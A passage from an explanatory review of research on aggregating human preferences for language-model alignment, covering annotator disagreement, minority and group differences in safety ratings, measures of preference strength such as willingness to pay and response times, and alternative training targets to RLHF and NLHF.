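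On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Strong preferences therefore often conflict, but these figures don't show whether the outvoted side usually feels more strongly. The individual labels are public, so researchers could check whether the lone dissenter in a 3–1 split is more likely to choose "significantly" than a majority annotator.

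A looser definition of disagreement gives much higher figures. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five responses each to gender-related prompts. They rated toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities on five-point scales. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their scores differed 85% of the time. That figure includes one-point differences, so it doesn't show how often people took opposite sides.

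People can also prefer different responses while finding both acceptable. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysians to judge three AI-written responses to each of 107 prompts about local issues. Three participants judged the responses to each prompt and could accept any number of them. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority approval, so a method that keeps one winner would discard a response that most of its judges accepted.

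That 79% is weak evidence of distinct points of view, because chance would produce about the same figure. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, at least two responses would have had majority approval on about 80% of prompts. The result does suggest that people whose preferred response loses may often be only slightly worse off, since someone who accepts two responses is not badly served by either. Chua and colleagues did not measure how strongly people preferred one acceptable response to another, and they did not train a model.

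### Groups that disagree repeatedly

A persistent minority is easier to find when many people of known background judge the same material. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 173 raters from India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. In the other part, 123 Americans all rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, leaving 104.

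The 104 raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. The researchers counted a rater's verdict on a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question. By this measure, about 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The scale does not record how unsafe a rater found the conversation, so DICES can show who disagrees but not how much they care.

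*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) gives an example from this dataset. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called the conversation unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%). Of all 104 raters, 61 called it unsafe, so the majority agreed with most of the Black raters. But this result depended on the pool's makeup. If the pool had been 80% White and 20% Black, and each group had voted in the same proportions, only about 43% would have called the conversation unsafe.

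One conversation is not enough to establish a stable difference. With groups this small, a gap of 34 points would arise by chance in about one of every fifty comparisons, so a search through 350 conversations would find about seven such gaps even if the groups did not differ. The history of racist violence makes a real difference plausible here, but a pattern across many items is stronger evidence.

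Such a pattern appears in DIVE, a dataset of images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in similar numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. The raters judged 1,000 images alongside the prompts that produced them, and raters from at least 20 of the 30 groups judged each image. The researchers divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, 1.3 to 1.4 for Black raters under 44, and 0.98 for men as a whole.

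People within the same group still disagreed a great deal. Overall agreement in DIVE was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect agreement. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a similar scale within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity. Knowing someone's background therefore only slightly helps predict how they will judge a particular response. A model that predicted the group's average preference for every member would still be wrong about many of them.

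Carelessness probably explains some of the remaining disagreement, but not all of it. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that led them to that label. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. On 43% of the contested posts in the test set, they split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

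In 58% of cases where two annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, more than half of all the words they had highlighted were the same. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have noticed the same content but applied different thresholds for calling it hateful. But with only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, HateXplain cannot show whether a dissenting label reflects a community's view, one person's unusual standard or a mistake.

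*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which covers both everyday requests and sensitive topics. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose among the same responses. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, so researchers can look for people who are repeatedly outvoted. Annotators picked the best of four responses and explained 44% of their choices in writing. These explanations may hint at how much someone cares, but the choices alone do not show it.

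### How severely different groups rate the same harm

Severity ratings come closer to measuring intensity than choices or yes-or-no answers do. In DIVE, raters used a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful" to rate how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table shows how often a randomly chosen rater from one group would give a higher score than a randomly chosen rater from the other, where 50% would mean no difference between the groups.

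| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| A woman scores higher than a man | 55% | 52% |
| A Black rater scores higher than a White rater | 57% | 53% |
| A Gen Z rater scores higher than a Gen X rater | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The gaps by gender and ethnicity are small, but they are larger when people rate personal harm than on the other question. Differences in how people use the scale cannot easily explain this increase, because someone who habitually chooses high numbers would do so on both questions. Such differences could still explain the part of the gap that both questions share.

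To see when these differences would change a decision, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and checked whether each average crossed a threshold for "unsafe". Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups would each flag 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the other raters would usually pass. White raters would usually pass 17 (about 4%) that the others would flag. These rates would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters. An earlier Google study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), also found that groups differ in how severe they judge harms to be, and that the differences depend on the type of harm.

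The same group may be stricter on one question and more favourable on another. Ali and colleagues estimated that women rated responses as more toxic than men did, and that Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. They found no significant difference between Black and White participants in toxicity ratings. A general tendency among Black participants to choose high numbers would have raised both scores, so the pattern looks more like a difference of opinion about particular qualities.

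Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose a more systematic way to examine how groups use a scale. They check two things:

- whether items that a group scores 4 turn out to be violations more often than items it scores 3, and so on down the scale; and
- whether the group gives higher scores to violations than to acceptable items.

The two results combine into a single measure between 0 and 1. A group that picks numbers at random, or gives nearly everything the same score, does badly.

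The measure depends on a reference for what counts as a violation, and Mishra and colleagues use either the verdicts of trained raters who follow written rules or the scores of the other raters. A group that recognizes a harm everyone else misses would therefore get a low result, much as a careless group would. The measure is also based on the order of a group's scores, so it does not show whether one group's 3 reflects a worse experience than another group's 4.

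The wording of a question can make ratings better reflect what raters personally have at stake. In one of the datasets in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), people rate how upsetting they find something, from "not at all" to "extremely". Being upset is itself bad for the rater, whereas a calm observer can judge that something is harmful. The study converts the five answers to 0 through 4. Like a Borda count, this treats every step as equally large, although the step from "very" to "extremely" upsetting may matter much more than the step from "not at all" to "a little".

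Fixed examples can also help people use a scale in the same way. *PluriHarms* (2026), the source of the harm ratings discussed earlier, gave raters a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as the example for 100. Raters disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to fairly high harm, where the two examples offer the least guidance. Many individual raters also gave inconsistent scores to similar prompts, so part of this spread is noise.

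All these harm scales record how strongly people object to something, but not how strongly others want it, and better wording would not change that. Suppose forty people give a frank medical answer the highest harm score and sixty give it a zero. The sixty might not care about getting the answer, or they might urgently need it. They would give it a zero in both cases, so the ratings cannot show which side has more at stake.

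### Scores for rival responses

A rating scale that runs from bad to good can record both how much people like an answer and how much they dislike it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Some conversations were about anything the participant liked, and others were about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses.

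The gap between a person's scores for two responses roughly measures how strongly they prefer one to the other. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider partly for that reason. They also warn that slider ratings are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people.

PRISM has another drawback for studying outvoted minorities. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely scored the same response, and most prompts have no majority and minority to compare. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters of nearly identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Individual preferences still differed when the subject was the same.

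Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of annotators affects people who were not consulted. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people at random, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how other groups had rated that model. All-male panels tended to choose models that served the wider US population less well. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 White Americans chose models with slightly better results for the population as a whole but worse results for people who were not White. A higher overall average can therefore come with worse results for a minority, even when everyone gives numerical scores.

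No model suited everyone. An American participant who saw the most popular model's answer alongside answers from three others had a 45% chance of rating it highest. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice, but most people would still have preferred another model's answer. These tests concern the choice of one existing model for everybody, so they do not show what would happen if a developer trained a model on the scores.

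### What trained models learn from split labels

*Diverging Preferences* found that reward models gave contested and uncontested pairs similar leads, and it measured how well the size of the lead could identify contested pairs. If a reward model reflected disagreement, a strongly contested pair would usually have a smaller lead than a pair from the rest of the data. For standard reward models, this was true only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each response did better, at 58% to 65% with the researchers' own training methods. The text of a response therefore contains some clues that people will disagree about it, but a single reward score loses them.

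On MultiPref, a language model using a standard judging prompt picked a winner about as often in contested pairs (74%) as in pairs where annotators agreed (73%). When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A Nash run that takes its preferences from an AI model may therefore get a clear winner even on prompts that divide people.

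Muhumuza and colleagues trained three hate speech classifiers on HateXplain, all based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels and another from the share of annotators who chose each label. The third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately and then averaged the predictions. All three matched the majority label on at least 80% of the unanimous posts, but only 55% to 58% of the contested ones. On contested posts they matched a dissenting annotator about 30% of the time.

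That is roughly two predictions matching the majority for every one matching the dissenter, the same ratio as in a 2–1 vote. The classifiers therefore did not clearly exaggerate the majority's view, despite the paper's title. (The paper's figure of about 70% for predictions matching the majority seems to include predictions that matched nobody.) Majority labels had a clearer effect on confidence. When the classifier trained on them made a mistake on a post that divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the classifier that modelled annotators separately.

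Ali and colleagues trained chat models on the same responses but combined the toxicity ratings in different ways. They used direct preference optimization on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and scored the toxicity of the results with GPT-4o-mini.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | 0.158 |
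| Keep the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on only the majority rating. Part of the advantage could come from having about three times as many ratings to learn from. But averaging, like taking the majority, leaves one rating per response, and it worked nearly as well as keeping them all. An average retains some information about intensity. If two people give a response 2 out of 5 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. The comparison is imperfect because three people choosing among five scores will often produce no majority.

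The number of points on the scale also mattered. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged them into three points and 0.198 when they kept only "agree" and "disagree". The two-point version also dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data. These results suggest that finer ratings contain useful information, but they don't show that the minority was better off, because Ali and colleagues did not ask the outvoted participants whether they preferred the new models. If the minority had found a response harmless, a less toxic model might have suited them worse.

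In a separate test, models trained only on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained only on men's, by 0.035. A model's behaviour can therefore reflect the standards of the group that rated its training data. However, each model learned from only one group, so the test does not show which group prevails when a developer combines both groups' ratings.

Existing chatbots do not always follow the majority either. Zhang and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries covered by Community Alignment. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones, in reply to everyday requests. Preferences in each country were spread widely around a balanced middle. The English responses of 21 leading models were nearly all secular and focused on self-expression. They matched the preferences of only 41% of people, so the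 survey does not show a majority overruling a minority.

The responses shown to annotators can leave out the one a minority prefers. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses to a prompt from the same model, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. If annotators never see the response a group wants, neither RLHF nor NLHF can learn that the group prefers it, even if annotators are asked how strong their preferences are.

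Some of the most direct results come from simulated raters. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) programmed 60 raters to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers and generated 971 comparisons. A single reward model predicted 56% of one group's choices but 40% and 41% of the others'. Separate reward models for different kinds of preference raised the figures to between 64% and 73%. The paper describes the best-served group as a majority, but each group had 20 members, so the result does not show that larger groups are better served. The simulation also did not model how strongly raters held their preferences, and the researchers did not train a language model on the rewards.

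Zhang and colleagues likewise used GPT-4o instead of people to label the data when they tested whether models could learn particular values. Simulated raters are useful for checking how an algorithm treats preferences that the researchers already know, but they are less reliable as substitutes for real groups. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of a given demographic group, its scores correlated with that group's at only about 0.23, though larger models may do better.

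None of these studies both measures how strongly people on each side care and trains a model with a Nash method. PRISM has suitable scores, but few of its responses were scored by more than one person. DICES and DIVE have items rated by many people but record only objections, and Ali and colleagues trained models without NLHF. A direct test would need many people to score the same responses, with some repeated ratings to measure noise. Researchers could then use those people's choices to train one copy of a model with NLHF and another with RLHF, and ask the same people to score each copy's answers.

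## Asking annotators how much a difference matters

Developers can ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, or infer it from how quickly they choose or from patterns across their answers. Much of the case for measuring this rests on trade-offs between prompts rather than disagreements between people. A model that improves on one prompt may get worse on another, and pairwise comparisons don't show which change matters more, even when only one person's opinion counts.

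### Trade-offs between prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. An accurate model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and a polished model has slightly better style on the other two. The polished model wins two comparisons out of three. But if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the accurate model is far better overall.

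Training involves many such trade-offs, because a model has limited capacity and developers keep it close to the reference policy. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO). The average error fell, but the error on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started.

Their proof that comparisons are not enough uses only two prompts. Suppose the accurate model is better on a medical prompt and the polished model is better on a request for a poem. One developer cares more about the medical prompt and another cares more about the poem. They agree which response to each prompt is better, so they give identical labels. Any method that uses only those labels must pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them. The argument is the same as for the running example and its twin, with prompts in place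 of people.

Whitfill and Slocum also show what information is missing. If a developer's preferences between models satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility, the value of a model is

the sum over prompts of the average r(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the value of response y to prompt x. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt never changes which model is best, but multiplying those scores by ten can. Comparisons fix only the order of the responses to each prompt, so they leave this multiplier open.

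Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe the problem as an election in which prompts are the voters and a model's strategies are the candidates. They assume that the model already has a fixed set of strategies and that post-training only changes which one it uses for each prompt. Because the model cannot always tell what kind of prompt it has received, it must use the same strategy for many prompts. The table illustrates one of their examples with numbers.

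| Strategy | Easy prompt 1 | Easy prompt 2 | Hard prompt | Total | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the model has to use one strategy for all three prompts, the cautious one is best, although it does not come first on any of them. RLHF favours the direct strategy, which has the most Borda points. NLHF does too, because the direct strategy beats each of the others on two prompts out of three.

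Zhao and colleagues prove that every method that relies on comparisons can fail in this way. For any pretrained model, there are utilities for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The loss that Gölz and colleagues describe comes from disagreement between people, but this one can occur when one person supplies every label.

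Zhao and colleagues give backtracking, in which a model goes back to check and correct its earlier reasoning, as a practical example. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that contained backtracking with a correct answer that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, usually preferred the answer without it. Because both answers were correct, every pair resembled the easy prompts in the table, where caution brings no benefit. Measuring how much backtracking helps on hard prompts would require a different experiment.

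Asking annotators for a few numerical ratings could greatly reduce the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps this loss below a constant factor, and the number of ratings it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that annotators could flag especially poor responses or say how strong some of their preferences are.

### Putting a price on an improvement

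Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for their willingness to pay, a measure that economists often use for goods without a market price. The annotator names the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. The advantage over a rating scale is that $5 is five times as much as $1, which need not be true of ratings of 5 and 1.

The reward model then learns to reproduce these amounts instead of predicting choices. Training minimizes the average of

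(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²,

where w is the amount the annotator would pay to move from response y to response y′. If several people judge the same pair, the best-fitting difference in reward is the average of their amounts, with a minus sign for people who prefer y.

This would solve the problem in the running example if everyone's amounts matched their utilities. The sixty would each pay 0.1 to get A and the forty would each pay 0.9 to get B, so B's reward would be 0.30 higher. In the twin, A's reward would be 0.50 higher. Both gaps equal the true differences in average utility.

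To test the method, Whitfill and Slocum built CardinalPrefs, a public dataset of over 25,000 judgments on prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, for about $15 an hour. The annotators said each judgment took about 6–10% longer when they had to name an amount. In one judgment, an annotator assigned a value of 6.34 to an explanation of data structures over a response containing only the error message "#NAME?". In another, an annotator assigned 0.13 to a slightly more formal and informative description of the nuclear family. On a small set of shared examples, the annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

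### Three experiments

In the first experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, named an amount, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training could only shift the balance between the two models. Ordinary DPO therefore leaned towards the model that won more of the three comparisons, and a cardinal version of DPO towards the one with the larger total amount.

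Cardinal DPO favoured the model the annotator preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. (These add up to more than 100%, presumably because either choice counted as right when an annotator liked both models equally.)

This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that choices leave out. But the same annotator supplied both the amounts and the final verdict, so the experiment could not test whether one person's amounts are comparable with another's. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the advantage.

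The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact difference between two scores, while ordinary DPO learned only which score was higher. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with cardinal DPO had a 50% higher average score than one trained with ordinary DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. Human annotators would not report their preferences this precisely, so the result shows what the method could gain from ideal data.

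The third experiment trained the same Mistral model on CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the annotator did.

| | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
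| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, an automated test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO was no better than ordinary DPO on the average pair, but it did better on pairs that mattered more and worse on purely stylistic ones. This trade-off is intended, since annotators usually name small amounts for style. The differences are modest, though, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for them. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With a weaker penalty, cardinal DPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 50%, while with a stronger one both ranked only 34% correctly.

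### From one developer to many people

Whitfill and Slocum aim to satisfy only the developer's preference, and they say explicitly that they are not combining the preferences of different people. In Coyne's terms, their annotators extend the designers' judgment. Only one annotator judged each pair in the training data, so CardinalPrefs cannot show whether a minority cares more about a response than the majority does.

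Applying the method to a population would require a common scale. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. They justify this on the grounds that multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number never changes which model that person prefers. But the multiplication changes how much the person counts when a developer adds people's utilities together.

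Suppose the sixty in the running example name about $0.10 for every improvement they judge, and the forty name about $0.90. After the division, everyone's amounts have a typical size of 1, so A wins by 60 to 40, as in a majority vote. The forty keep their greater influence only if they care unusually strongly about this prompt compared with others they judge, much as they would with an equal budget of votes. The division can also penalize annotators for the prompts they happen to receive. An annotator who judges dangerous medical errors will name more widely varying amounts than one who judges greetings, so each of their dollars will count for less.

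Wealth makes the choice of scale harder. A poorer annotator might name a tenth of what a richer one does for an improvement that matters just as much to both. Whitfill and Slocum don't account for this, because they assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much money they have. Dividing each person's amounts by their spread removes the distortion, but it also removes the difference between two equally wealthy people, one of whom cares ten times as much. The amounts look the same in both cases, so a developer would need other information to tell the cases apart.

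The annotators also never paid what they offered. People may name higher amounts when no money changes hands, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier experiments to argue that stated and paid amounts usually don't differ much. If everyone overstated by the same percentage, the models' ranking would not change. The bias would do more harm if people exaggerated only on some subjects, for example by naming a high price for a safety correction because it seems responsible. Many of the prompts came from other people's conversations, so the annotators were often pricing answers they would never use themselves.

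### Grades and ties

Annotators can choose a grade such as "slightly better" or "much better" more easily than they can name a price, and many datasets already include such grades. It is hard to decide how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". By default, Khorasani and colleagues space the grades equally, so the second grade counts twice as much as the first.

Equal spacing works in the running example. The sixty call A slightly better and the forty call B much better, so B wins 80 to 60. In the twin, A wins 120 to 40. But if only 20 people in a hundred preferred B, with the same individual stakes, A would win 80 to 40 even though B would still have the higher total welfare. B would win only if "much better" counted more than four times as much as "slightly better".

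*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a way to learn the spacing between grades from the data. It treats each grade as a range of reward differences and fits the boundaries between the ranges during training. The resulting models predicted the strength of new preferences to within one grade about 85% of the time, though this is a lenient test on a scale with only a few grades. If the method fits one set of boundaries for all annotators, it also assumes that "much better" means the same thing to everyone.

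Letting annotators declare a tie can reveal something about how strong their preferences are, even if they don't grade that strength. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that forcing people to choose can make indifference look like disagreement. If ties are allowed, indifferent people can declare one instead.

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the running example, the sixty would probably declare a tie, and B would win 40 to 0. In the twin, A would win 60 to 0. But this instruction can give a few people too much influence. If 99 people each gained 0.1 from A and one person lost 0.9, B would win 1 to 0, even though A's total welfare would be 9 points higher. Zhao and colleagues recommend the approach only for tasks where a coarse standard of success is good enough.

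### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate average utility from one choice per person, without knowing who made which choice.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain choices and response times together. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two responses, A and B. The running total drifts at a speed v, which is the difference in utility between them. The person chooses A if the total reaches b first and B if it reaches −b first. A stronger preference means a faster drift and usually a quicker choice. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula with a choice consistency β of 2b.

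The average time to decide is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. At β = 5, each of the sixty in the running example takes about 2.3 times as long to decide as each of the forty. At β = 50, they take 8.9 times as long, close to the true ninefold difference in stakes. Response times are therefore most useful when people choose so consistently that their labels show little more than how many people prefer each option.

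Echenique and colleagues give quicker choices more weight. They set the weights so that the weighted average of the choices equals the average utility difference, and they estimate b from how often very fast choices occur. With unlimited data, this method finds the response with the highest average utility, so it avoids the minimum loss that Gölz and colleagues proved for single comparisons without decision times.

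The guarantee requires everyone to have the same b, that is, to be equally cautious. If the forty wanted more evidence than the others before deciding, their slower choices would make them look less concerned than they are. Response times also include reading time. An extended version of the model allows for this, but two long answers may take minutes to read and only seconds to choose between.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They measured how closely each estimate matched the average of the participants' individual preferences, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from choices alone scored about 0.994, and estimates that also used response times scored 0.998, a consistent but small improvement. They did not test the method on comparisons of model responses.

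*ResponseRank* (2025) tested response times as a sign of preference strength in the MultiPref dataset and found them hard to use, probably because the annotation procedure was complicated. Agreement between annotators worked better, but it measures how many people take each side, not how much they care.

### Several answers from the same person

Asking each annotator two questions can distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one. Suppose a hundred people choose between a formal and a casual answer to each of two prompts. Indifferent people choose at random, and people with a strong preference always follow it.

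| | Formal both times | Casual both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a preference | about 25 | about 25 | about 50 |
| Half strongly prefer formal answers, half casual ones | 50 | 50 | 0 |

On each prompt, the vote is about 50–50 in both populations. Developers can tell the populations apart only by linking each person's two answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends that preference datasets include checks that can distinguish a lack of preference from real disagreement.

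Asking people twice can also distinguish less extreme populations. At β = 5, A's win rate is 38% both in the running example and when all hundred people prefer B by 0.1. If everyone judged the pair twice, with independent errors, 29% would change their answer in the running example and 47% in the mildly agreeing population. But repetition adds no information if people always choose what they prefer.

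Asking different questions can help even when people make no errors. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's utility for a response as a weighted sum of the response's features. A developer can then vary the trade-offs between features in the questions. Someone who would give up a lot of useful detail to avoid a joke must care more about the joke, relative to detail, than someone who would give up only a little.

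Under their assumptions, a developer can learn the population's average weights by asking many people for one comparison each, as long as the comparisons cover many different trade-offs. Those averages are enough to find the response with the highest total welfare. With two comparisons per person, the developer can learn the whole distribution of weights and so also see how unequally a response would affect people. One comparison per person can also be enough to learn the distribution if each person also reports whether the difference in utility exceeds a fixed threshold.

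These results depend on the strong assumptions that developers know the relevant features and can produce a pair of responses for any trade-off between them. Ge and colleagues also scale everyone's weights to the same overall length, so someone who cares nine times as much about everything counts no more than anyone else. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that anonymous comparisons cannot, in general, reveal the average reward.

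Annotators can also choose the best of three responses instead of the better of two. Suppose two responses contain nearly the same joke, the third is plain, and people split 50–50 on every pair. If half the population likes jokes and half does not, about 50% will choose the plain response and about 25% will choose each joke. If people's tastes for the three responses are unrelated and vary equally, each response will get about a third. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (*Learning Correlated Reward Models*, 2025) prove that best-of-three choices can reveal which responses appeal to the same people, while comparisons of two responses cannot.

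They fix the overall scale by convention and assume that utilities across the population follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Under these assumptions the majority's choice is always best overall, which rules out the running example. Best-of-three choices could help a developer personalize a model by learning which people share tastes, but the proof does not show that these choices would reveal a minority with more at stake than the majority.

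## Training targets that give minorities more weight

A developer has to choose a training target, a rule for turning many people's preferences into a policy, however annotators report those preferences. NLHF's target follows the majority. Other targets give weight to a group's share of the population, its worst outcome or the intensity of its preferences, and some protect particular claims regardless of the vote. The table applies several targets to the running example and its twin, with no penalty for departing from the reference policy. The highest conceivable total is 100.

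| Target | How often the model produces A: running example, twin | Total welfare: running example, twin | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice (NLHF) | 100%, 100% | 64, 96 | Choices |
| Proportional to votes | 60%, 60% | 76, 76 | Choices |
| Maximin (raise the worse-off group) | 10%, 90% | 91, 91 | Cardinal |
| Total welfare | 0%, 100% | 94, 96 | Cardinal |
| Product of utilities | 0%, 100% | 94, 96 | Cardinal |
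| Personalization | Always for the sixty, never for the forty, in both | 100, 100 | Each user's own choices |

The three cardinal targets require different information. Total welfare requires a common unit, but each person's scale can start anywhere. The product of utilities requires a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Maximin requires both, since it compares how well off the groups are. Personalization avoids the problem in this example because each person can have what they prefer.

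### A share of the answers for each group

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy should produce each response roughly as often as people rank it first. Its axiom of population-proportional alignment requires that if a share w of people rank a response first, the policy produces it with a probability of at least α × w, where α is above zero and may depend on the population. An α of 1 means exact proportionality.

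Their other new axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its rankings. Only a group that makes up the entire population can guarantee that the policy picks its favourite response. Kim and colleagues also require two standard properties. Moving a response up in people's rankings must never lower its probability, and the policy must favour a response that everyone prefers. RLHF and NLHF without a penalty both violate the two new axioms.

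Picking a person at random and producing that person's favourite would satisfy all four. But with three or more responses, pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each one first, because populations with different favourites can have identical win rates. Comparisons do give an upper limit. Everyone who ranks a response first chooses it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate, u(y). The method of Kim and colleagues sets

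π(y) = u(y) / (the sum of u over all responses).

With two responses, this policy is exactly proportional. It is also proportional in the cycle described earlier, where 45, 30 and 25 people ranked X, Y and Z first. The lowest win rates there are 45%, 30% and 25%, so the policy produces each response with a probability equal to the share of people who ranked it first. The maximal lottery gave X, Y and Z probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%.

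The method can also favour a response that nobody ranks first. In the earlier example of three equal groups, W was everyone's distant second choice, with a utility of 0.01. Its lowest win rate is 67%, against 33% for each group's favourite, so the method produces W 40% of the time and each favourite 20%. Average utility is still about 0.20, compared with 0.01 under NLHF, which always produces W. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. With twenty responses, the guarantee can be at most 10% of a group's fair share.

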